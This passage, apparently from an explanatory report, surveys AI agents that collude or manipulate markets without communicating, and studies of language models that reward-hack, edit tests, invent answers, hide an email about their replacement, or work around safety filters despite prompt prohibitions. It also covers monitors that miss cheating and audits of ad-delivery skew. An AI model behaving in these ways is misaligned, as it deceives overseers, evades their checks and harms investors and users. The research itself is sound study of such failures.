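| A breaks ranks | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

Both traders do better in the cartel than in competition, but each can gain for one period by breaking ranks. Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the cartel's:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

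They replaced the informed traders with Q-learning agents and ran each market 1,000 times, continuing each run until no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods. With two agents and little noise, Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% higher than under competition. The agents colluded across the whole range of noise levels, but least at intermediate levels. Adding more agents, up to nine, generally reduced collusion. As collusion increased, prices contained less information about the asset's value and the market became less *liquid*, meaning that orders moved the price more.

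### Two routes to the same result

When noise is low and many investors are information-insensitive, the agents settle on what economists call a *price-trigger strategy*. They trade gently as long as the last price was close to what gentle trading would produce. If the price moved much further, they trade aggressively for a short time, which reduces both agents' profits.

The agents reach this strategy without any model of each other. Early in training, they mostly act at random, and aggressive orders earn the most. As random exploration fades, both agents trade aggressively, their profits fall, and so do the Q values of aggressive orders. Eventually, gentle orders have the higher Q value after a moderate price move. Gentle trading produces another moderate price move, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large price move, aggressive orders still have the higher Q value, which works like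 a punishment for deviating from gentle trading.

Dou and colleagues checked this by forcing one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. It gained and the other agent lost. In the next period both traded aggressively and did worse than usual. The researchers also disturbed the price with an outside order. The agents did not react when this order was 0.25% of the size of an agent's average order. They reacted with similar strength to orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, as one would expect from a trigger.

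When there is a lot of noise, an agent can infer little from the last price about what the other agent did, so the trigger can't work. The agents still end up trading gently, because of a bias in how they learn. An aggressive order that happens to coincide with a burst of random buying can lose a lot of money. The agent then lowers its estimate of that order's value, Q, and stops choosing it, so the estimate is never corrected. A lucky aggressive order raises Q too high, but the agent then repeats the order and the estimate comes back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and it mostly affects aggressive orders. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to deviate in this market, the other did not react.

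They call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases, each agent earned an average of about 54 in the model's units. With little noise, this profit came almost entirely from the information-insensitive investors. With a lot of noise, those investors lost 88 in total and the noise traders lost 20.

### What stops the collusion

Hiding the last price from the agents ended the collusion in the low-noise market, where Δ fell to zero. Dou and colleagues ran this test to confirm the mechanism, but it is also the clearest remedy in the study. It works during training, so whoever designs the agent's inputs would have to apply it. An exchange could hardly apply it to everyone, since traders need to see prices.

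The same remedy could backfire in other markets. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity may worsen the learning bias behind the second route. In noisy markets, collusive profits depend on the *forgetting rate*, the weight an agent gives each new result when it updates Q. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, a higher forgetting rate increased these profits because a single bad result then counts for more. A developer could lower the rate, but the agent would learn more slowly.

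A trading firm that uses such an agent has little reason to ask for either change, since it profits from the collusion at other people's expense. If it wanted to compete, it could in principle make its own agent trade larger amounts. In the invented example, this would eventually bring both traders down from 18 to 16. Dou and colleagues forced an agent to stop colluding for only one period, so they did not test whether a firm could end the collusion this way.

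The choice of supplier may also matter. All the agents in the main simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. The March version describes this as helpful but not essential to collusion, and compares it to a cartel whose members coordinate through a shared supplier. Two firms that buy trading agents from the same developer could end up in this position without knowing about each other's purchase, and neither could discover it by examining its own agent.

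### Is it collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", counting 322 uses of it and its variants in the Wharton paper's 44 pages. He points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, while the paper's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results instead. The traders must earn more than they would under competition because they trade less aggressively, and each must be able to gain for one period, at the others' expense, by trading more aggressively. Both routes meet this definition, though Dou and colleagues concede that other researchers might not count the second as collusion because it comes from a learning bias.

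Brown's objection seems stronger against the second route than the first. An agent that avoids aggressive orders after some bad luck isn't coordinating with anyone, even if its competitors benefit. In the low-noise market, deviating from the arrangement triggers a costly response that keeps it in place, much as it would in a human cartel. The dispute over the word affects whether the law can reach the firms involved, though not how much other investors lose. As Dou and colleagues explain, antitrust enforcement depends on finding explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, and these agents provide neither.

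### Manipulation through genuine trades

Spoofing depends on orders that the trader usually doesn't want filled, but an agent can also manipulate a market with trades it completes. A *financial benchmark* is a published figure, often calculated from trading prices, that determines the payout on other contracts. A trader who holds such a contract can profit by moving the benchmark, even if the trades that move it lose money.

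Suppose an agent's contract pays $1,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises. The agent overpays for shares and loses $300, but its purchases push the benchmark up by 50 cents and the contract pays $500. The agent is $200 better off, and whoever holds the other side of the contract has lost $500. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) found this pattern in a simulated market. The manipulator did worse in its trading but much better on the benchmark. The other traders were worse off in the market as a whole, as were outsiders with money on the opposite side of the benchmark. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, the agent was trained only to maximize profit.

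A firm could not catch this by looking for cancelled orders, because the agent doesn't need to cancel any. The firm would have to compare the agent's trades with its contracts, which a different department may hold. A firm that trains its own agent could take the simple precaution of rewarding only trading profit, which would leave the agent no reason to move the benchmark. But the agent then couldn't take the firm's other holdings into account for legitimate purposes either.

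Agents can also coordinate a rise and fall in price without communicating. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes follow-up work by Goldstein, Dou and Ji in which the agents can plan ahead instead of only reacting to past results. When the asset's value rises, the agents buy together and push the price above that value, then sell together as the price falls back. They profit at the expense of *momentum traders*, who buy because the price has been rising.

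### Laws that depend on intent

The US ban on spoofing covers traders who intend to cancel their orders. Under the regulator's guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing, and Byrd infers that inadvertent spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation. In this account, neither the firm, which intended to make a profit, nor the agent, which has only a table of estimated rewards, formed the intention the law requires.

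The benchmark case raises the same difficulty. If a person repeatedly bought shares at a loss while holding a contract that gained from the purchases, the losses would suggest a motive. A trained agent can produce the same records without anyone at the firm having planned the trades, and the firm might not know why the agent made them.

Goldstein argues that the intent requirement rests on the belief that human traders could hardly sustain collusion without communicating, which is why regulators have looked for communication. If algorithms can collude without it, its absence no longer suggests that a market is competitive. Goldstein therefore suggests the approach may need to change, but does not propose a specific rule.

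If the law dropped intent, it would need another way to distinguish spoofers from ordinary market makers. Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require that firms run a set of detectors for unwanted behavior, as evidence of good faith. The firm would be accountable for its precautions, which are easier to prove than an algorithm's intent. But a firm could comply by using a detector that its agent has already learned to evade, so the regulator would need to use its own detectors to test the agent. Some rules already require trading firms to have a way to stop an algorithm, whatever its owner intended.

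### From the simulator to live markets

Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets better than laboratory experiments on people do, because people may behave differently in an experiment and a trading algorithm would not. This is a fair point about the algorithm, but the simulated market also has to be realistic. In Byrd's simulation, the ten order-book traders followed fixed rules and kept responding to the misleading bids in the same way, whereas real traders might learn to distrust them.

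The amount of training is another difference. The agents studied by Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per millisecond, that is from under six hours to more than eight years of US trading time. Firms can shorten the wait by training agents in simulated markets first, as hedge funds often do. The agent would then meet competitors it had not trained against, and the simulations of collusion give little guidance on how long its learned strategy would last.

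Other simulations suggest that the outcome depends on the type of agent and the market. In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), AI traders learned roughly the general form of the optimal strategy, but when many of them traded together, they earned less than that strategy would have, because each agent's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from. Having many learning agents in a market can therefore reduce their profits instead of raising them, although liquidity suffered here too.

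There is less evidence on trading agents built on language models. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Q-learning agents as investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. The Q-learning agents coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models considered what others were likely to do, but coordinated less well because their beliefs differed. The study was not about manipulation, but it is a reason not to assume that language models would collude as Q-learning agents do.

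Language models could also manipulate markets in ways that Q-learning agents cannot. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) examines pump and dump schemes, in which a trader talks up an asset and then sells it. An agent that can both trade and post publicly could learn that certain posts raise the price of assets it holds. A firm that checked only its agent's orders would see an ordinary purchase and sale.

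Learning algorithms are already in use on real exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, as chair of the SEC, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. But his remark doesn't document a specific case, and neither Byrd nor Goldstein identifies a live agent that learned manipulation by itself. Investigators would need an agent's orders, reward and training history to confirm that it had learned the strategy and that nobody had programmed it. Public market data is anonymous, so outsiders can't link a series of orders to one trader, and Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms.

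## Language models told not to use a forbidden strategy

A business that builds a product on a language model controls the model mostly through written instructions. The standing instructions go in the *system prompt*, a text the model receives before each conversation or task. Rewriting this text takes minutes and, unlike reranking a trading agent's actions, requires no figures from inside the system. When the model uses a strategy the deployer rejects, the obvious first response is therefore to tell it to stop.

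In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described a test of whether instructions could stop OpenAI's o3 from cheating on an automatically scored software task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran o3 20 times with each of four additions to the prompt and counted how often the first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack had "a nearly negligible effect", and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

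o3 cheated unusually often on this kind of task. Across a larger set of tasks, METR caught an early version of the model cheating in only 0.7% of runs. Twenty runs per prompt is also a small number, and the true rate behind 14 out of 20 could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The result therefore applies to a model that already has a strong tendency to cheat on the task at hand, which is the situation in which a deployer would most need the instruction to work.

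A misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on another task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so clearer instructions might help there.

In a one-week replication that BlueDot published, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Spelling out what the task required made no difference, but adding a line saying that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification cut this to three runs in ten. The project did not train the model, so the threat could not have changed its rewards in the way a fine would. The project's author calls the effect brittle and could not identify a general principle behind it.

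### The same question put to newer models

Much stronger models have since replaced o3, and they respond to instructions somewhat better on average. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents that were told to predict an outcome from a table of data and score as high as they could on a public test. In one version of the task, the same sources, such as individual users or devices, appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's earlier results instead of learning to predict. A hidden second test showed that this strategy, which raised the public score, was useless for new sources.

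Half the runs included a rule against shortcuts of this kind, and the rule cut the average cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking agents to judge each experiment's validity as they recorded it didn't reduce cheating. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight models on programming problems with faulty automatic checkers. A one-line instruction against cheating reduced the average cheating rate from 23.6% to 16.9%. These averages cover only models that cheated in at least 8% of runs in an initial screening. Gomez dropped six others that fell below that threshold.

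The table also includes figures for two Anthropic models, taken from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's own tests on tasks that no one could complete honestly. Each figure in the table is the share of runs in which the model cheated.

| Test | Model | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
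| Prasad and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Gomez | Eight models | 23.6% | 16.9% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, impossible computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Anthropic, impossible computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The same kind of instruction had very different effects across models, and in two rows the rate went up, though the increase for DeepSeek is within the margin of error. A deployer can't assume that a prohibition that worked on one model will work on its replacement.

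Other parts of the prompt also affect how often models cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested a "guardian" cue, named after criminologists' term for someone whose presence discourages an offence. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of runs without the cue and 75% with it, while the cue hardly changed the rate for the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Repeated failure and criticism raised the rate across the three models from 68% to 86%, but a threat of shutdown did not change it. These comparisons were not part of the registered plan, so they need follow-up. If they hold, deployers who criticise a model's poor work may be encouraging it to cheat.

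Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a late 2026 model, is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. The company's monitoring still caught cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That rate is much lower than in the tests above, but those tests deliberately put models in situations where cheating gives them an advantage. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes replays in which a Claude model acted harmfully no less often when told that its target was a real and uninvolved person.

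### How reasoning training raises the rate

Most of these tests involve programming or data analysis. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings that cover a wider range of tasks, including some that resemble ordinary office work.

| Setting | What counts as specification gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving the feedback link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones |
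| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that suggests replacing the assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy coding | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
| Hard coding | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice: score | Picking a wrong answer that the grader will reward |
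| Multiple choice: action | Picking a harmful action that earns a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the specification in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

To find the source of the tendency, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of released models. In each pair, the developer had given the later version further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later version gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier version had already learned from other models' written reasoning. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301% in coding settings. The training had included many coding problems, so the models may have learned to game specifications while solving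 them.

Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier versions often failed to get far enough in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat. This matters little to a deployer, because the training that makes a model useful also makes it more likely to game its instructions.

Many suppliers let customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers, which gives deployers a way to influence how often it games the specification. All six models in this comparison gamed it more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Deployers can't assume that turning reasoning off would reduce gaming further, because the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning.

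### Why a prohibition has to name the strategy

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried forbidding the specific exploit in each setting. For example, they told the customer-service model not to let the outcome of a conversation decide whether it shared the feedback link. These prohibitions lowered the overall rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had little room to improve. They cut the rate almost to zero in the sales setting but made much less difference in the coding settings.

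The researchers could write these prohibitions because they had planted the exploits themselves. They expect weaker results in practice, where nobody knows all the exploits in advance. In the sales setting, for example, the model could reach its quota by claiming a colleague's sale, selling a discontinued product or offering too large a discount. A manager who had seen only the claimed sales and banned those would leave the model two other ways to reach the quota.

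A general ban on cheating covers all three, but the model must decide what counts as cheating, so the ban does little to prevent an action that the model describes as good work. Prasad and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of the runs in which it cheated.

Forbidding a result instead of a method sometimes helps. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of that model by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test in which a policy ruled out a certain modification. The model found an indirect way to make it. Anthropic closed the loophole by stating that the policy was meant to prevent every path to the modification, including indirect ones. But someone had to notice the loophole first, and it was not obvious that the deployer would object to it, because the customer had benefited.

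A rule can name the forbidden strategy and still fail. The rule that Prasad and colleagues added mentioned overlapping sources and duplicate data, the shortcuts in two of their three tasks, and most of the agents hardly changed. The result probably differs from the one in the sales setting because the sales rule describes the forbidden act more directly. Recording a colleague's sale is one recognizable step, whereas an agent can learn from overlapping data through many ordinary-looking modeling choices and has to work out for itself that the rule applies to them.

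### Giving the model another way to finish

Models often cheat when a task has no honest solution, so a deployer can give them an acceptable way to stop. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this in the data-entry and coding settings. In data entry, they told models to skip any task they couldn't solve. The rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%.

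In the coding settings, the model could enter a command to end the task without submitting anything. This worked less well than letting it skip an item, possibly because skipping one item still leaves a useful set of answers, while ending a coding task leaves none. Across the settings, the option to skip or quit sharply reduced specification gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but it had no effect on other models' gaming or slightly increased it.

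Gomez gave models a tool for reporting a suspected fault to an independent authority, as a more constructive alternative. The study used nine problems whose checkers rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. A model could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. Each of the eight models attempted every problem five times per condition, for a total of 360 runs in each.

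| What the deployer added | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| One-line instruction | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy naming the two forms of cheating | 9.7% |
| Written policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models never cheated. The two Gemini models still did, but their combined rate fell from 40% to 21%. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with only the policy or only the tool than with neither.

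The combination did not measurably reduce the share of problems solved, which was 52.5% with it and 50.6% without it, and the cost per run was about the same. The policy alone raised the cost by 14%, perhaps because models deliberated longer when they knew what was forbidden but had no way to report the problem. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault, so a deployer could repair it and remove the reason to cheat.

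Some of the benefit came from the prompt's wording. The prompt that introduced the tool told models that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", so this condition combined a new option with an instruction to use it. Gomez also counted any edit to the tests as cheating, even when the submitted program was correct. These cases made up 70 of the 193 runs counted as cheating across the four main conditions. A deployer who needs the tests to stay intact would count them too, but one who cares only about the program would see a smaller problem and a smaller benefit.

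With both additions in place, 15 of the 19 remaining cases involved edits to the tests. A deployer could prevent those by making the test files read-only, so instructions and limits on permitted actions can each prevent violations that the other does not. Someone also has to read the reports filed through the reporting tool. Gomez studied agents working alone, and notes that competing agents in other research have filed false reports against each other.

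### When the deployer's own tuning causes the harm

Some suppliers let deployers *fine-tune* a model, which means continuing its training on examples the deployer provides. This gives deployers a small part of the developer's power to change the model, but they can also accidentally train it to use a harmful strategy.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to win over an audience. In separate experiments, the models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. A model wrote two versions for each subject. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different life stories, each of whom chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model to produce text like the majority's choice.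 In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts about each version. They tested the results on 1,024 new subjects per task. They presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

The prompts included instructions to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the article. Even so, most kinds of undesirable content became more common after training. The table gives the share of texts that a separate language model flagged before and after training with text feedback.

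| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Training reinforced whatever the audience's preferred texts had in common, and some of those texts were misleading, although nobody rewarded the models for deception itself. In one example, a pitch for a watch case began to mention soft silicone, which was not in the product description. In terms of the earlier theory, truthfulness was an attribute missing from the objective. The instruction to be truthful stayed in the prompt but did not affect which text the audience chose.

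In their summary, El and Zou report results in relative terms, including a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, and the engagement gain means that the trained Qwen model won about 57.5% of its contests against the original, where 50% would be a tie. Other pairings in the summary mix results from different experiments. El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that produced that gain raised misleading claims by only 5.7%. For elections, they pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

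The disinformation measure is also narrow, since it flags any number missing from the source, even if it is true. The results depend on the simulated audience too. With the original audience, which was based on life stories, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 combinations of model, training method and measure. When El and Zou used demographic profiles instead, it increased in 13 of 20. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric rose in every case with both audiences, but encouragement of unsafe acts mostly fell with the demographic profiles. Real customers might punish invented claims that a simulated audience cannot check.

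El and Zou did not train a model without the instruction to be truthful, so their experiment can't show how much the instruction achieved. It might have prevented a larger increase. It was clearly not enough to cancel the effect of training, and a company that measured only sales would not have noticed the increase. A deployer could check each pitch against the product description and discard false ones before choosing the winner, so that training would not reinforce false claims. El and Zou did not test this.

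Stronger prohibitions during fine-tuning also carry risks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four open models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with three loopholes described in the system prompt. Forbidding their use delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it. When the prompt forbade cheating, the models' written reasoning also often hid or disguised it. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic found that such prompts can make a model's wider behavior worse. This is plausibly because a model rewarded for breaking a stated rule learns to break rules in general. A deployer that fine-tunes a model would do better to close the loophole in the scoring than to rely on forbidding its use.

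Suppliers can also limit what customers train. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election task as unsafe but accepted their sales and social media tasks. The restriction therefore depended on the topic and would not have stopped a shop from training a model to sell dishonestly.

### What the developer can do with full access

Developers can change far more about a model than a customer with a fine-tuning service can. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which reduced the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas quite different from the training examples. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A deployer who fine-tunes a model on examples of the one behavior it wants to remove probably faces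 a similar risk that the model will improve on those examples and stay the same elsewhere.

Developers can also automate the search for remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten in small open models, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A deployer with enough technical skill could in principle use such methods on an open model, but would first need a reliable measure of the failure, which deployers lack when a strategy takes them by surprise.

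Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, in which one kind of training carried over to new situations and another did not. Developers can't yet reliably tell in advance which kind they have.

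Harmful habits learned in training can also spread to other situations. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks with known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them, then took seriously harmful actions in simulated tests where doing so would raise its score. It seemed well behaved in tests without an obvious score to pursue. A deployer that tested such a model in ordinary conversation would probably find nothing wrong, and might discover the problem only after giving it a target.

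Qi and colleagues write that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that one contributing fault, biased reasoning, has become less common across its successive models. It tentatively credits changes in training, and also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce. Customers get such improvements only when the developer releases a new model.

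### Filters on the output

A filter that blocks or flags outputs doesn't rely on the model's cooperation, but like the spoofing detector, it can catch only what it recognizes. METR compared two ways of finding cheating in an older Claude model's work, having another language model read the record of each run and checking for suspiciously high scores. Together they found five cases. The language model caught four and the score check caught three. Both methods also raised many false alarms, so people had to review what they flagged.

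That arrangement is reasonable for a research group checking a few hundred runs, but a business answering customers can't review every alarm by hand. It can set the filter to block more and lose some good answers, or to block less and let some harmful ones through.

A filter may work better if it can read the model's reasoning, but suppliers often withhold it. When METR built a tool to detect cheating in o3's private reasoning, OpenAI had to run it for METR. OpenAI applied the tool to 2,752 past requests and returned the 15 most suspicious and ten others chosen at random. The reasoning in the flagged cases revealed the cheating. Ordinary customers have no such arrangement. Even with access, a filter could miss some cheating, because the models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* sometimes cheated in their code without any sign of it in their reasoning.

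Suppliers run their own filters, mainly against dangerous uses, and test results show how much strict filtering can lower a model's scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when testers counted its blocked answers as failures. On another test, some requests were passed to an older model instead of being refused. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on diverted tasks, for a combined 22.0%. Passing a flagged request to another model therefore seems to lower scores much less than refusing it, at least where few requests trigger the filter. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1, although its filters still block some harmless requests. Customers can't adjust these filters, and those that want to block something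 else have to build their own.

### Changing the model

Changing the model can matter more than changing the instruction, as in the boat puzzle. In the tests of impossible computer tasks, Claude Mythos Preview cheated less often without an instruction than Claude Opus 4.6 did with one. But the ranking of suppliers depends on the test. Claude models had the lowest rates in the eight settings built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, while a later Claude model, Opus 4.6, had the highest rate of the seven agents that Prasad and colleagues tested. In Gomez's study, the Gemini models were the most resistant to correction.

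A low cheating rate can also be misleading when an agent does little work. In the study by Prasad and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 cheated in only 20.8% of runs, far less than any other agent, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. It cheated in 46.8% of the runs in which it did record experiments. A deployer comparing models should therefore measure how much useful work each one does as well as how often it cheats, preferably on the deployer's own tasks.

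A deployer who switches to an open model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, can change the model's internal activity directly as well as give it instructions. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger as a task goes badly. Weakening this pattern slightly while the model worked cut its cheating rate from 97% to 39%. The finding did not fully carry over to all three models in the study. In one, the pattern distinguished failing runs from successful ones, but not failing runs that cheated from those that did not. The method also requires expertise that few businesses have, and an open model may be less capable than the one it replaces.

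A deployer that runs an open model on its own computers can at least keep using the version it has tested. A supplier that hosts the model can replace it at any time, as OpenAI did when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o, and the deployer then has to test its instructions and filters again.

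## Audits of ad delivery that advertisers could not correct

A business that uses a language model can rewrite the model's instructions. An advertiser can change the ad, the budget, the objective and sometimes the audience, but it usually cannot tell the platform's delivery algorithm to show the ad to women and men equally often. Researchers have bought ads on several platforms to find out how delivery becomes skewed and how much the advertiser's changes help.

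### How an auction creates skew

When several ads compete for a slot on a Facebook user's screen, the one with the highest *total value* wins. In documentation that Ali and colleagues quote, Facebook lists three ingredients of total value: the bid, the estimated action rate, and the ad's quality and relevance. A common way to write the combination is

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

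The *estimated action rate* is the predicted chance that a given user will do what the advertiser is paying for, such as clicking. The platform computes this rate and the quality score, and often chooses the bid too.

Suppose the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click on a job ad, so the estimated action rates are 0.02 and 0.01. Suppose also that the quality score is zero and the best competing total value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the advertiser bids 10, the ad has a total value of 0.2 for each man and 0.1 for each woman, so it wins 20% of auctions for men and 10% of auctions for women. The table extends this invented example to other bids, assuming equal numbers of auctions for each sex.

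| Bid | Auctions won, men | Auctions won, women | Men's share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for everyone | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 20 for everyone | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| 10 for men, 20 for women | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 100 for everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Doubling the bid doubles the ad's wins among both sexes, so two men still see it for every woman. The ratio starts to change only above a bid of 50, when the ad already wins every auction for men. An advertiser that can't afford to buy nearly every slot therefore has to bid more for women than for men to change the ratio.

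The same skew can arise when women and men are equally likely to click. Suppose both estimated action rates are 0.02, but other advertisers bid more to reach women, so the competing values for women run from 0 to 2. A bid of 10 again wins 20% of the auctions for men and 10% of those for women. The advertiser would see identical results in both cases, although the skew comes from the platform's prediction about this ad in the first case and from other advertisers' spending in the second.

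### Separating competition from prediction

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of competition by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. This fits the second version of the example, since an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions for the people other advertisers want most. Advertisers could also use their budget as a crude way to shift the audience, but high budgets in this test overshot an even split. An employer that wanted an even split would have to find the right budget by trial and error, and might not be able to afford it.

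The researchers then kept the budget constant and changed the ad. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male on average, while one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. When each ad contained only the web link, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding audience and 40% of the cosmetics audience. Putting the headline and text back made little difference, but adding the picture restored the large skew.

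Facebook very probably classified ad images automatically and chose the audience accordingly. Ali and colleagues tested whether the platform was instead learning from users' first reactions. They took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw blank white squares but software could still read the image data. When the ads were open to all US users, the audience was 58% men for the "male" squares and 44% men for the "female" squares. The visible versions gave much the same results. Users could not have reacted differently to pictures that looked identical, so their reactions could not explain the difference between the squares' audiences.

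An advertiser can change the picture in its ad. Putting the bodybuilding photograph on the cosmetics ad brought delivery closest to an even split, but putting the cosmetics photograph on the bodybuilding ad did not. Even where a swap works, the advertiser must choose a picture for its effect on an unseen classifier, and that picture may no longer suit the product.

Ali and colleagues ran ads for jobs in 11 occupations, using five pictures for each, four showing people of different sex and race and one without people. All the ads ran at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so they faced the same competition. In the most extreme cases, the people shown the ads were 72% white for lumber jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs. The audiences that saw housing ads also varied, from 51% to over 72% Black.

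Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They could then count a view in Raleigh, for example, as a view by a white person. They also ran each housing ad with the regions swapped, to check that they were not measuring local tastes.

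### Jobs that require the same qualifications

A platform could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. This matters legally because US employment law lets advertisers prefer people with the qualifications that a job genuinely requires. In their 2021 study, Imana and colleagues addressed this objection by advertising pairs of similar jobs whose employers or industries had different proportions of women.

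| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (over 50%) |
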